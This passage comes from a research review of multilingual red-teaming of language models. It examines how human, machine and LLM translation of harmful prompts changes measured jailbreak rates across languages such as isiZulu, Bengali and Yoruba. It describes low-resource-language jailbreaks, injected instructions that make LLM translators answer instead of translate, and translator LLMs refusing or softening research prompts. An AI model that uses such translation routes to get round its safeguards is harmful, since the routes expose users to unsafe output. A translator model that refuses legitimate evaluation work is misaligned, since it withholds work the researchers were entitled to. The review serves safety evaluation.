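The higher figures seem to come from an appendix that breaks down the human-led results by model. Its isiZulu and isiXhosa rates match those of the best speaker in each language, while its English rate matches that of the weakest English speaker. Averaging the appendix's rates across the five languages gives exactly 77.08%. The best speakers exceeded the automated rate by 28.4 points in isiXhosa and 29.7 points in isiZulu, close to the increases in the conclusion. The smaller increases are therefore the better ones to cite as an average effect.

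The overall human-led rate of 75.82% probably gives more weight to languages in which the speakers held more conversations, since the simple mean of the paper's five human-led rates is 72.11%. The automated total weights all five languages equally. With equal weights on both sides, the overall rise from the automated to the human-led rate is 12.3 points instead of 16.0, and is smaller than the rise in English alone.

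### The correlation with translation quality

Marx and Dunaiski also report strong correlations between translation quality and jailbreak success in the automated test: 0.87 for BERTScore, 0.91 for METEOR and 0.92 for BLEU. They don't say what each data point was. It probably wasn't an individual conversation, since a yes-or-no outcome rarely correlates that strongly with a continuous score, especially after a filter has removed most of the low scores.

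The four languages' average quality scores correlate with their automated harmful rates at 0.87 for both BLEU and METEOR and 0.94 for BERTScore, similar to the published range. With only four data points, neither a correlation of 0.92 (p = 0.08) nor one of 0.87 (p = 0.13) is significant.

Any other property that puts the languages in roughly the same order would also correlate strongly with the harmful rates. The paper lists each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training: 0.0095% for Afrikaans and Kiswahili, 0.0011% for isiZulu and 0.0007% for isiXhosa. These shares correlate with the harmful rates at 0.96, more strongly than any of the translation scores. When a language has little text online, Google Translate translates into it less well and the target model understands it less well, and a correlation across four languages can't separate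 the effects of these two problems.

### A mismatched figure for Kiswahili

In a single-turn test, the researchers also sent the models Google Translate versions of 47 MultiJail prompts. English had the lowest harmful rate for every model. Only DeepSeek exceeded 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

In the original MultiJail paper, Deng and colleagues measured a Kiswahili unsafe rate for GPT-3.5-turbo of 7.94% with plain prompts and 83.49% with a jailbreak instruction attached to every prompt. Marx and Dunaiski contrast the results above with the 83.49% rate and infer that newer safeguards have made plain translation much less effective. The right comparison here is the plain-prompt rate, which is lower than DeepSeek's 13.0%.

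The two tests differ in too many other ways for this to show that safety has worsened. But the paper gives no evidence that the rate for plain Kiswahili prompts fell from over 80%, and later work shouldn't cite it for that claim.

### Unrelated responses and what they may mean

The automated isiXhosa and isiZulu conversations produced more unrelated and nonsensical responses than the others, though the paper doesn't give the rates. We would expect this if faulty translations kept the models from understanding the requests, so poor translation may well have lowered the harmful rate in these two languages.

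Strong safeguards are unlikely to explain the low automated rates. In the appendix, GPT-4o produced harmful content in 10 of 11 human-led conversations in isiZulu and 8 of 9 in isiXhosa. The samples are small and come from the most successful speaker in each language, but they show that GPT-4o can follow a harmful conversation in both languages and often doesn't refuse. An evaluator who saw only the automated rates of 46% and 49% might wrongly conclude that the models are safer in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English.

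But the unrelated responses, like GPT-4's unclear responses in Hmong, could also come from the target model's poor command of the language. To find out how often this happens, we need prompts corrected by a native speaker.

### Corrected prompts that models still misunderstood

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They translated the prompts into Yoruba with Google Translate and had a native-speaking linguist correct the result. Native speakers then judged 120 responses per model and language, deciding whether each was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

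| Model | Understood, English | Understood, corrected Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, corrected Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% | 92% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 31% | 16% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 8% | 34% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99% | 8% | 13% | 1% |

All the models received the same Yoruba text. Gemini understood nearly all of it, so the prompts must have been mostly intelligible. Qwen3 therefore failed to understand them mainly because of its own limitations, and better translation could do little to raise its harmful rate. Llama 3.1 8B often just repeated the prompt, which an evaluator using uncorrected translations could easily attribute to errors by Google Translate.

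The measure of understanding isn't fully reliable. Annotators judged that GPT-4o Mini understood 72% of the Yoruba prompts but only 50% of the English ones. It refused 47% of the English prompts and 1% of the Yoruba ones, so the annotators may have counted some refusals as failures to understand. This doesn't affect the Yoruba scores for Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 8B, because those models almost never refused Yoruba prompts.

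*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers two of the Stellenbosch languages, Kiswahili and isiXhosa. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 100 harmful English prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and native speakers corrected the drafts without changing the content. GPT-4.1 labelled each response as "jailbroken", "refused" or "deflected" (roughly the same as "invalid").

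For another version of the prompts, native speakers adapted the English text to African settings before it was translated, for example by naming local exams and institutions. Akinode and colleagues also tested the adapted prompts in English. The averages below are calculated from their results for the eight models with figures in all three languages.

| | English | Kiswahili | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|---|
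| Original content, jailbroken | 3.3% | 6.0% | 13.4% |
| Original content, deflected | 1.8% | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| Adapted content, jailbroken | 14.9% | 15.5% | 18.6% |

With the original content, all eight models deflected more often in isiXhosa than in Kiswahili, even though native speakers had corrected both sets. Claude Sonnet 5 deflected 44% of the time in isiXhosa and 8% in Kiswahili. Some awkward wording may have survived the corrections, but the models would probably still produce much of the unrelated output in isiXhosa if a person did all the translating.

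In TukaBench, adapting the content raised the jailbreak rate by about 12 points in English, 10 in Kiswahili and 5 in isiXhosa. Marx and Dunaiski suggest that Afrikaans speakers in the Stellenbosch study did better partly through "culturally relevant translations". But a speaker who adds local detail changes the request as well as its language, and these results suggest that such changes can raise the rate at least as much in English.

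The main results in both studies cover only corrected prompts, so they can't show how much the corrections changed the unsafe rate. For TukaBench, at least, finding out would take little work, because its translators started from a machine draft of every prompt and logged the errors they found. Sending the uncorrected isiXhosa and Kiswahili drafts to the same models would show whether those errors raise or lower the rate while the speaker, conversation and content stay the same.

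## What changes when a general-purpose language model does the translating?

No published study appears to have tested the same target models on human, machine translation system and LLM translations of the same harmful prompts. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* and *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* compared human translation only with Amazon Translate and Google Translate, so we don't know whether replacing Google Translate with GPT-4o or Gemini would raise or lower the unsafe rate.

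The available evidence is about how LLM translators behave. An LLM may refuse to translate a harmful prompt, respond to it as if it were a request, or tone it down. Any of these can change the unsafe rate, even if the other translations are excellent.

### Refusals to translate

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested how further training on harmless text affects a model's safety in nine languages. Their harmful prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 English requests on 44 topics. They translated these with Google Translate because, they write, language models often refuse such prompts, though they don't say which models refused or how often. Native speakers then reviewed the translations and rewrote some of them. The team translated the harmless training text with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they objected to refusals,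 not to LLM translation in general.

*LLMs for Translation* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate two historical texts into English, one sentence at a time. The model left 208 of 755 sentences untranslated in the first text and 363 of 1,699 in the second, German text. A second attempt translated only 34 of the missing sentences in the first text and 36 in the second, so about 23% and 19% of the sentences remained untranslated.

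The second attempt recovered 16% of the failed sentences in one text and 10% in the other. It should have recovered most of them if the failures were random, so something about the sentences themselves probably caused most of the failures. An evaluator who has the same problem with harmful prompts can't expect retrying to solve it, and can't treat the missing prompts as a random sample.

Refusals are much rarer on general text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that on Flores-101, a standard translation test, GPT-3.5 returned empty outputs for 0.55% of translations and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. The researchers read all 132 cases, which involved subjects such as drugs, explosives and sexual content. Few sentences in Flores-101 touch on such subjects, but most prompts in a safety test do.

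Whether a sentence was blocked also depended on the target language. One model's filter allowed an English sentence about an apartment exploding to be translated into Polish but blocked its translation into Czech. If this happens when a safety test is translated, the Polish and Czech versions will contain different sets of prompts, and the missing prompts may explain part of any difference between their unsafe rates.

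However, LLMs don't always refuse to translate unsafe text. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, a collection of 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. The collection was built to test guardrails, which are filters that flag unsafe text, and about 77% of its texts are unsafe. GPT-4o mini translated all of it into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The finished set has 1,341 texts in each language, so the model must have returned something for every text.

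The researchers told GPT-4o mini that it was an expert translator, asked it to keep the rude tone and gave it sample translations, which may have helped. The content may also have mattered, since much of it came from web forums, and a model may be more willing to translate an insult than a request for bomb-making instructions. We can't tell which made the difference without a test of the same texts under a plainer instruction.

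Another way to reduce refusals is to train the LLM further on translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested this on toxic comments translated into English, and Llama 3.1 8B refused less often after the training. But the training could also make the translations less useful for detecting toxicity in low-resource languages. Safety tests usually need translation out of English, so the size of either effect may not carry over.

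### What happens to the rate when prompts are missing

Suppose an evaluator has 100 source prompts and the LLM translator refuses to translate 20 of them. The target model gives unsafe responses to 8 of the remaining 80. If the evaluator drops the 20 untranslated prompts, the reported unsafe rate is 10%, regardless of how the target model would have responded to those 20.

If 20 of 100 prompts are dropped and the target model responds unsafely to 8 of the other 80, the measured unsafe rate is 10%. If the model would have responded safely to all 20 dropped prompts, the rate for the full set would be 8%, so dropping them raises the measured rate. If it would have responded unsafely to 6 of them (30%), the rate for the full set would be 14%, so dropping them lowers the measured rate.

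| | Missing prompts would be 0% unsafe | Missing prompts would be 10% unsafe | Missing prompts would be 30% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 prompts translated | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| The 20 refused prompts dropped | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal text sent to the target model by mistake | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The last row assumes that nobody notices the refusals. The target model then receives 20 apologies instead of 20 harmful requests, and none of its replies to them are unsafe.

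More generally, let m be the share of prompts that the translator refuses, p the unsafe rate on the translated prompts and q the unsafe rate that the refused prompts would have had. Then:

- rate for the full set = (1 − m)p + mq
- error from dropping the refused prompts = m(p − q)

The evaluator knows m and p but not q. In the example, q could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the rate for the full set could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. The width of that range always equals the share of missing prompts. With 20% of prompts missing, a 25-point gap between p and q causes a five-point error, about as large as any published single-turn difference between human and machine translation.

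It is hard to say which direction the error usually takes. An LLM translator probably refuses the most blatant requests. A target model with similar safety training would probably refuse them too, so q would be low and dropping the prompts would raise the unsafe rate. But safety training may work less well in a low-resource language, where the target model might comply with the same requests. Then q could be high, and dropping the prompts would lower the rate.

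The first and last columns of the table could therefore describe one test in two languages, with true rates of 8% and 14%. After dropping the refused prompts, the evaluator would report 10% for both and conclude that the model is equally safe in both languages. The topics of the missing prompts could make this error worse. For example, a translator that refuses requests about weapons would remove prompts on one of the topics where Zhang and colleagues found the largest gaps between languages.

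Google Translate or a person could translate the 20 missing prompts. That would restore the full set, but the prompts most likely to be sensitive would then have a different translator from the rest, so the result would no longer measure the effect of using an LLM.

### Refusals that look like translations

An evaluator who can't read Amharic can easily notice an empty output, but not a refusal written in fluent Amharic. The report on *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter for harmful prompts from the company Astroware AI, notes that a check for English refusal phrases can miss refusals in the target language.

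Astroware also used a verifier meant to reject softened or sanitised translations. In a pilot on Amharic, it wrongly rejected 29 of 30 translations. A team that dropped every rejected translation would have lost nearly the whole set to the verifier's errors.

The Meta researchers had a milder version of this problem. They used an automatic detector to find refusals by Llama 3.1 8B and asked people to check some of the results. The detector was right every time for Thai and German, but only 75% of the time for Malayalam, 70% for Ukrainian and 40% for Levantine Arabic. If the Arabic figure holds beyond the results that were checked, more than half of the Arabic outputs flagged as refusals were not refusals, and discarding them all could remove usable translations.

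An evaluator therefore needs someone who reads the language to check the translator's output, or at least a back-translation of all of it. Otherwise a high refusal rate by the translator can look like safe behaviour by the target model.

### Answering the text instead of translating it

An LLM translator receives its instructions and the text to translate as one stream of words. If the text is a question or a command, the model can treat it as part of its instructions. A dedicated translation system doesn't have this problem because it takes no instructions.

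In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave harmless questions to the systems entered in the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. In one version, each question stood alone. In another, it followed an instruction to answer the question and not translate it. The correct output was a translation of everything, including that instruction.

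GPT-4o mini labelled each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The researchers also recorded whether the output ended in a question mark, as a translated question should. The last two columns below are calculated from those results.

| Type of system | Labelled an answer, plain question | Labelled an answer, with instruction | No final question mark, plain question | No final question mark, with instruction |
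|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose LLMs | 6% | 46% | 2% | 38% |
| LLMs fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 2% | 5% |
| Commercial online systems | 7% | 14% | 0% | 6% |

There is little sign here that LLMs answer a plain question when asked to translate it. GPT-4o mini labelled 6% of the general-purpose LLMs' outputs as answers, but it also labelled 7% of the online systems' outputs that way. Virtually all of the online systems' outputs ended in a question mark, so that 7% were almost certainly mislabelled translations. The 6% is probably mostly error as well.

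The added instruction made a large difference. Rates were 32 points higher for general-purpose LLMs than for the online systems on both measures, so the gap is more credible than either rate alone. The two measures differ for LLMs fine-tuned for translation. Their outputs were labeled as answers 26% of the time, but only 5% lacked a final question mark, so most of the outputs labeled as answers were probably translations.

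A plain harmful request resembles the first version of the test. Attaching a jailbreak instruction makes it resemble the second, because jailbreak instructions often tell the model to disregard earlier instructions. LLM translation may therefore be fairly reliable for MultiJail's plain prompts but much less reliable for the jailbreak instructions that Deng and colleagues attached to them. If the translating LLM answers a prompt instead of translating it, the target model receives that answer, and its reply will usually be safe or invalid.

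An LLM may also answer some texts and refuse others for the same reason, which is that it treats the text as addressed to itself. It will then answer a harmless question but often refuse a harmful request. Miceli-Barone and Sun used only harmless questions, so their results can't show how often this explains a refusal. The general-purpose models they tested, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, are also more than two years old, and newer ones may be better at keeping the text separate from the instructions.

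### Softened translations

A translator can also return a fluent translation that is milder than the original. In a safety test, this could lower the unsafe rate by turning a harmful request into one the target model can safely answer. It is the hardest of these behaviours to notice because nothing appears to be missing.

There seems to be no published measurement of how often LLMs soften harmful prompts when translating them. Chua and colleagues write that most standard translation models either sanitise toxic text or mistranslate regional slang, but the paper gives no figures for this. They told GPT-4o mini not to soften the tone or make it more polite. They report no results without that instruction, so we can't tell whether it was necessary or whether it worked.

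To prepare sample translations of 20 Singlish texts, language professionals reviewed drafts from GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and could write their own version if none was good enough. After three rounds of selection, people had written 11 of the 20 final translations in Chinese, 11 of 20 in Tamil and 18 of 20 in Malay.

In Malay, the professionals often replaced standard spellings in the LLM drafts with colloquial ones to keep the tone of the Singlish. They evidently found the drafts too formal, and that formality is a mild kind of softening. It needn't affect the unsafe rate, since a threat means the same thing in standard spelling. But the target model would receive a prompt less like what people in Singapore write, and might respond differently.

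*Translate, then Detect* offers some indirect evidence on whether general-purpose models tone down toxic comments when translating them. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the original and one fine-tuned for translation, translated comments into English, and an English classifier then tried to separate the toxic ones from the rest. In higher-resource languages, the classifier did better with the fine-tuned version's translations. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because the original version toned down toxic comments or only because it refused to translate them.

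### Do LLMs translate better?

The studies below measured the quality of LLM translations of harmful or specialised text. None of them sent the translations to a target model and counted unsafe responses, so their scores can't be converted into unsafe rates.

Chua and colleagues asked language experts to rate 200 of GPT-4o mini's translations in each language from 1 to 5, along with the 20 translations chosen by the professionals (the gold set). The table also shows how similar a text was to the original after GPT-4o mini translated it out of Singlish and back. A higher score means greater similarity.

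| Language | Raters | GPT-4o mini (200 texts) | Gold set (20 texts) | LLM-written texts in gold set | Back-translation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | 3.83 | 4.07 | 9 | 77.10 |
| Malay | 2 | 4.09 | 4.08 | 2 | 80.14 |
| Tamil | 2 | 2.49 | 3.30 | 9 | 80.54 |

The gold set is too small to show whether GPT-4o mini matched it in Chinese or Malay. If ratings of individual texts have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about ±0.46. The Chinese difference of 0.24 is well within that margin, but the Tamil difference of 0.81 is outside it. LLMs wrote nearly half of the Chinese and Tamil gold sets, so this isn't a clean comparison of LLM and human translation.

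Chua and colleagues point out that the low Tamil score may partly reflect two strict raters. But those raters gave the gold set 3.30, so strictness alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini's translations scored so much lower. Chua and colleagues also note that Singlish borrows many words from Hokkien and Malay that have no direct Tamil equivalent.

Back-translation did not reveal this problem. Tamil had the highest similarity score of the three languages and by far the lowest rating from people. A model can translate a phrase badly and still recover the original when it translates its own wording back. The automatic comparison of each translation with the Singlish original was misleading too. For Chinese, it scored GPT-4o mini (69.50) above the gold set (66.62), but the raters scored the gold set higher.

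Automatic scores also failed to predict safety-relevant errors in a competition for systems that evaluate chatbots (*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, 2025). The organisers, Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, needed dialogues with safe and unsafe responses in seven languages besides English. On a small sample, a quality estimation model scored GPT-4o mini's translations at 0.7153 and GPT-4o's at 0.7116. The organisers chose GPT-4o mini because it cost much less and seemed just as good.

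People who checked the translated test set found that GPT-4o mini had made several errors that affected the safety of a response. A safe translation could therefore have kept the "unsafe" label of its English original, or the reverse. Mendonça and colleagues translated the test set again with GPT-4o, and a further check confirmed that it had translated the failed examples well. The seven languages were Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, so this problem isn't confined to languages with little training text.

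The paper doesn't report how many errors there were. The second check also favours GPT-4o more than a full comparison would, because it covered only the examples that GPT-4o mini had mistranslated. It would have missed any new errors GPT-4o made in examples that GPT-4o mini had translated correctly.

### LLMs and NLLB on health text

The closest evidence on what changes when an evaluator switches from NLLB to an LLM is in *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the largest version of NLLB to translate a World Health Organization course on hand hygiene from English into lower-resource languages. They then used Kimi K2, another LLM, to find and classify the errors.

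| Type of error | Gemini's errors minus NLLB's, average per language |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | −15.1 |
| Wrong terminology | −4.6 |
| Text left untranslated | −4.1 |
| Omission | +3.9 |
| Translation more specific than the source | +5.5 |

Gemini made fewer mistranslations in all eight languages but more omissions in seven of them. Kazakh accounts for 13 of the 31 extra omissions. This is probably a good trade for a health course, but it is a bad one for a harmful prompt if the missing words are those that made the request harmful. An overly specific translation could instead make a vague request more clearly harmful.

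These counts come from an LLM, and Merx and colleagues warn that nobody has validated this scoring method on low-resource languages. The course also gave Gemini no reason to refuse or soften anything, whereas harmful text might lead it to omit more.

Gemini's advantage also depended on how much text it received at once. It beat NLLB by 4.79 points on the chrF quality score when it could read a whole document, but the difference was less than 1.5 points when both translated one sentence at a time. Many harmful prompts are only a sentence or two long, so an LLM would have little context to use.

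The result also doesn't apply to every LLM. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B scored lower than NLLB on the health course, even with their best settings. On a separate set of Zulu news articles, a smaller version of NLLB scored 63.35, ahead of Gemini at 54.77, but Gemini led by about four points on Zulu literary text. An evaluator can't tell from these results whether Gemini or the smaller NLLB would translate harmful prompts into Zulu better, and would need a Zulu speaker to compare their translations of those prompts.

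## Why can a worse translation raise the unsafe rate in one test and lower it in another?

A bad translation can garble a harmful request so much that the target model no longer understands it. The model then replies with nonsense or something harmless, and the unsafe rate falls. But a bad translation can also leave the request understandable while losing the wording that safety training taught the model to refuse, which raises the unsafe rate. A translated test set can contain both kinds of error, and whether the measured rate rises or falls depends on which kind has the larger effect.

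### A simple model

Let c be the share of requests that the target model understands, and a the share of understood requests that it answers harmfully. If a misunderstood request never gets an unsafe response, the unsafe rate u is:

u = c × a

The numbers below are invented.

| Translation | Understood (c) | Harmful answers among understood (a) | Unsafe rate (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95% | 12% | 11.4% |
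| Machine, some damage | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| Machine, heavy damage | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The two machine translations weaken refusals equally, but one has a higher unsafe rate than the human translation and the other a lower one. A machine translation would match the human translation's unsafe rate of 11.4% if the model understood 57% of the requests (c = 57%). An evaluator would then see identical rates, even though the model had misunderstood 43% of the requests in the machine translation and 5% in the human one. So the one-point gap that Deng and colleagues found between human and machine translation doesn't show that the machine translations were good.

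The starting value of a matters too, because a can't exceed 100%. If a model already gives harmful answers to 80% of the requests it understands, a can grow by at most a quarter, so any translation that cuts understanding by more than a fifth must lower the unsafe rate. If the model gives harmful answers to only 2%, a could grow up to fiftyfold. We therefore expect poor translation to raise the rate more often when a test uses plain prompts on a model that refuses nearly everything, and to lower it more often when the test uses a jailbreak that already works.

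The published results support this only weakly. Machine translation gave a slightly higher unsafe rate on MultiJail's plain prompts, and the multi-turn jailbreaks run through Google Translate had lower rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English. The lower Bengali rate with Amazon Translate, also on plain prompts, fits only if the translations made the prompts much harder to understand.

### What the model leaves out

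Misunderstood requests do sometimes get unsafe responses. If b is the share that do, the formula becomes:

u = c × a + (1 − c) × b

When b is 5%, the unsafe rate is 11.65% for the human translation in the table and 12.5% for the heavily damaged one, so their order reverses. In the Yoruba test by Anyanwu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 11% of prompts but understood only 8%, so b can be above zero.

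A model may also understand a request only partly, or understand it but be unable to answer coherently in the same language. In the formula, an incoherent answer counts as a misunderstanding or as a safe answer, depending on how the judge labels it.

Finally, c depends on the target model as well as the translation. A strong model may correctly interpret a clumsy sentence that a weak one can't, so the same translation could raise one model's unsafe rate and lower another's.

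### One set of Bengali prompts, two opposite results

Deng and colleagues also ran MultiJail on three open models, and their results show c and a moving in opposite directions. The models were SeaLLM-v2, which was built for Southeast Asian languages; Vicuna, which was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had no specific safety training; and Llama2-chat, which had safety training.

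The table uses the share of responses that are valid as a rough stand-in for c, and the share of those valid responses that are unsafe as a stand-in for a. Both are calculated from the published rates.

| | SeaLLM-v2 | Vicuna | Llama2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid responses, English | 100% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Valid responses, Bengali | 40.6% | 25.4% | 59.4% |
| Unsafe among valid, English | 1.3% | 60.2% | 0.6% |
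| Unsafe among valid, Bengali | 64.1% | 92.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe rate, English | 1.3% | 57.1% | 0.6% |
| Unsafe rate, Bengali | 26.0% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Going from English to Bengali raised SeaLLM-v2's unsafe rate by 25 points and lowered Vicuna's by 34. Both models gave far fewer valid responses in Bengali, but a larger share of those responses were harmful. SeaLLM-v2 refused almost everything in English, so its harmful share could rise enough to outweigh the drop in valid responses. In English, 60% of Vicuna's valid responses were already harmful, and even a rise to 100% couldn't have made up for losing nearly three quarters of its valid responses.

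Native speakers translated these Bengali prompts, so the models' misunderstandings came mostly from their own poor Bengali. A poor translation could plausibly have the same effect, since it makes a prompt harder to understand and less like the English examples used in safety training. The stand-in for c is probably too high, though, because a model that misreads a prompt and gives a fluent, harmless reply is still counted as giving a valid, safe response.

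### GPT-4's unclear responses

Yong and colleagues describe four kinds of response that they labelled UNCLEAR, and these show how many different things can look like a failure to understand:

- GPT-4 repeated phrases or wrote nonsense. It may not have understood the prompt, or it may have understood it and been unable to write the language.
- It explained a sensitive word, such as "virus", and ignored the rest of the request. It had understood part of the prompt.
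- It misread the request, as with the theatre script. Google Translate may have chosen the wrong word, or GPT-4 may have misread an ambiguous one.
- It identified the language or translated the prompt into English. A correct translation would show that it understood the words but didn't treat them as a request.

Even this last kind can mislead. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 replied in Spanish to a Guarani request about using drones to spy on people, copying out the Guarani sentence and saying which language it was. Google Translate then put the copied sentence into English, so the back-translation reads as if GPT-4 had translated the request. The response is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 understood the request.

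Yong and colleagues also labelled a response REJECT if GPT-4 said it didn't understand the language, on the grounds that this works as an implicit safety mechanism. In Guarani, 18.27% of responses were REJECT and 15.96% were BYPASS, which is the unsafe rate. That unsafe rate could come from either of two cases. If every REJECT was a real refusal and every UNCLEAR response a misunderstanding, GPT-4 understood 34% of the prompts and answered 47% of those harmfully. If every REJECT was also a failure to understand, it understood 16% and answered all of them harmfully.

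The labelling rule matters less for Hmong because few responses were labelled REJECT. GPT-4 refused much less often in Hmong than in Zulu, but its unsafe rate was also lower, most likely because the language barrier made more requests or answers unintelligible.

### Measuring the gap for each prompt

The most detailed evidence on translation quality comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used item response theory. Exam boards use this method to find questions that are harder for one group of students than for another group of equal ability. Zhang and colleagues applied it with language models as the students and harmful prompts as the questions. They analyzed 1.9 million responses to MultiJail from 16 models, most of which were tested under several sampling settings.

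Their model gives the probability of a safe response as:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

- θ: how safe the target model is in general
- δ: how much safer or less safe that model is in this language
- β: how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ: how much harder this language makes all prompts
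- τ: how much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond what the other terms predict
- α: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero for English by definition. A positive τ means models respond less safely to a prompt in, say, Thai than one would expect from its English version and from Thai prompts in general.

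Several combinations of γ and τ could fit the same data, so Zhang and colleagues held τ close to zero for 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages. For the other prompts, the fitting method pulls τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value. The estimates are fairly stable, since the two sets of τ values correlated at 0.90 when the researchers split the data in half.

They then compared τ with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly lower τ, with an average rank correlation of about −0.10, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in τ. The correlation was −0.010 when they instead used native speakers' ratings of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts.

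Unreliable quality scores may explain some of this weakness. Correlations between the automatic measures and the native speakers' judgments averaged only 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. Bad translations were also rare.

Prompts that native speakers rated 1 or 2 out of 5 had a mean τ of 0.582, compared with 0.125 for those rated 4 or 5. At the average α of 2.72, a difference of that size would raise the chance of an unsafe response from 10% to 28%.

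### How a few severe errors can coexist with a weak correlation

Most of the difference in means comes from the six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme values of τ.

| Language | What the translation changed | τ | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Hot-wiring a car became warming it | 8.20 | 42.9% |
| Bengali | Illegal drugs became medicine | 5.19 | 69.6% |
| Chinese | Hot-wiring became a less clearly illicit way of starting a car | 2.41 | 88.0% |
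| Chinese | Drugging someone's drink became secretly drinking it | 1.80 | 91.1% |
| Bengali | Drugging someone's drink became drinking it | 1.67 | 93.9% |
| Bengali | A nuclear attack on a country became letting it build nuclear weapons | 1.33 | 69.2% |

If the mean of 0.582 covers all 40 translations rated 1 or 2, their τ values add up to 23.3, and these six contribute 20.6. The other 34 then average about 0.08, below the mean for good translations.

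That comparison is skewed because it removes extreme τ values from the bad translations but not from the good ones. At least 30 perfectly rated translations also had extreme τ. If those averaged 2 (an assumption, since the paper doesn't list them all), removing them would lower the mean for good translations to about 0.06. So without the extreme values, bad and good translations seem to have had about the same τ.

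Six prompts out of 945 have little effect on a rank correlation. The correlation uses only the order of the values, so a τ of 8.2 has little more effect than a τ of 2. Even if the six had the worst translations and the highest τ values, they would shift the correlation by only about 0.02. An evaluator looking for faulty prompts would still want to find them, since more than half of the responses to the Bengali car prompt were unsafe.

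The other 34 bad translations may have had no effect on safety, or some may have raised the unsafe rate and others lowered it, leaving an average near zero. The spread of their τ values could help to distinguish these two possibilities. If bad translations raise the rate in some cases and lower it in others, their τ values should vary more than those of good translations, even if the averages are the same.

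### The car prompt in other languages

The Bengali car prompt doesn't clearly show harm from mistranslation, because an error found only in the Bengali version can't explain a gap that appears in many other languages. For the same English prompt, τ was 8.56 in Swahili, 7.92 in Thai, and above 5 in Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. The Thai version isn't among the six mistranslations, so the native speaker must have rated it at least 3 out of 5.

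One possible reason is that "hot-wire" is strongly associated with car theft in English, while a translator may have to describe the act in more neutral words. The request would stay clear but lose a phrase that triggers refusal. Another possible reason is that τ measures distance from English. If a prompt is unusually easy for models to refuse in English, its τ will be high in most other languages, however good the translations are. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with other reference languages, pairs of lists of the 100 highest τ values shared only about 55 entries on average.

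It is also unclear why a question about warming a car got so many unsafe responses. The models may have inferred the intent from the mention of an alarm, or the judge may have marked harmless answers as unsafe because both safe scores on its scale require a refusal. In either case, the unsafe responses would belong to b in the formula above, since the translation did not preserve the source prompt's request.

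### Accurate translations with large gaps

A prompt can lose its force in translation even when the translator makes no mistake. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translation ratings and extreme τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to things specific to the United States, such as Social Security numbers or the FBI. In 5 of the 12, the speaker also thought the framing had changed, making the prompt seem less threatening, less specific, or more or less formal than in English.

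These cases most closely match the second effect, in which a model understands the request but doesn't recognise it as something to refuse. But there are only five prompts, and the speakers didn't know why any model answered. Zhang and colleagues say cultural mismatch plausibly contributes to the outliers, but they don't claim that it explains τ in general.

### Why these results don't compare human with machine translation

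Humans translated all of MultiJail, so the ratings, the six severe errors and the correlation of −0.10 come from human translations of varying quality. For XSafety, which used Google Translate, Zhang and colleagues found an even weaker correlation of about −0.02 between automatic quality scores and τ, but XSafety's requests differ from MultiJail's.

Their method would also miss damage that affects a whole language. If a translation system made every Swahili prompt equally awkward, γ for Swahili would absorb the effect and τ wouldn't change. Zhang and colleagues call translation quality a minor factor. That may well be true of differences between prompts in one language, but a poor translator could still shift the unsafe rate for the whole language.

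The study provides even less evidence about prompts that models can't understand. Zhang and colleagues treated invalid responses as missing, so a prompt that produced only nonsense would provide no evidence about τ. Only 0.7% of responses were invalid or missing. In a separate check on the Grok models, GPT-4.1-mini found signs of incomprehension in about 2% of responses in the three low-resource languages, and 4% in Javanese. The check counted any answer that engaged with the content as understood, so it would have missed fluent answers to a misread request. Still, c was probably high for most of these models, which leaves more room for bad translations to raise the unsafe rate than to lower it. The opposite was true of the small open models that Deng and colleagues tested, where bad translations had more room to lower the rate.

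### Translation errors in tests of knowledge and reasoning

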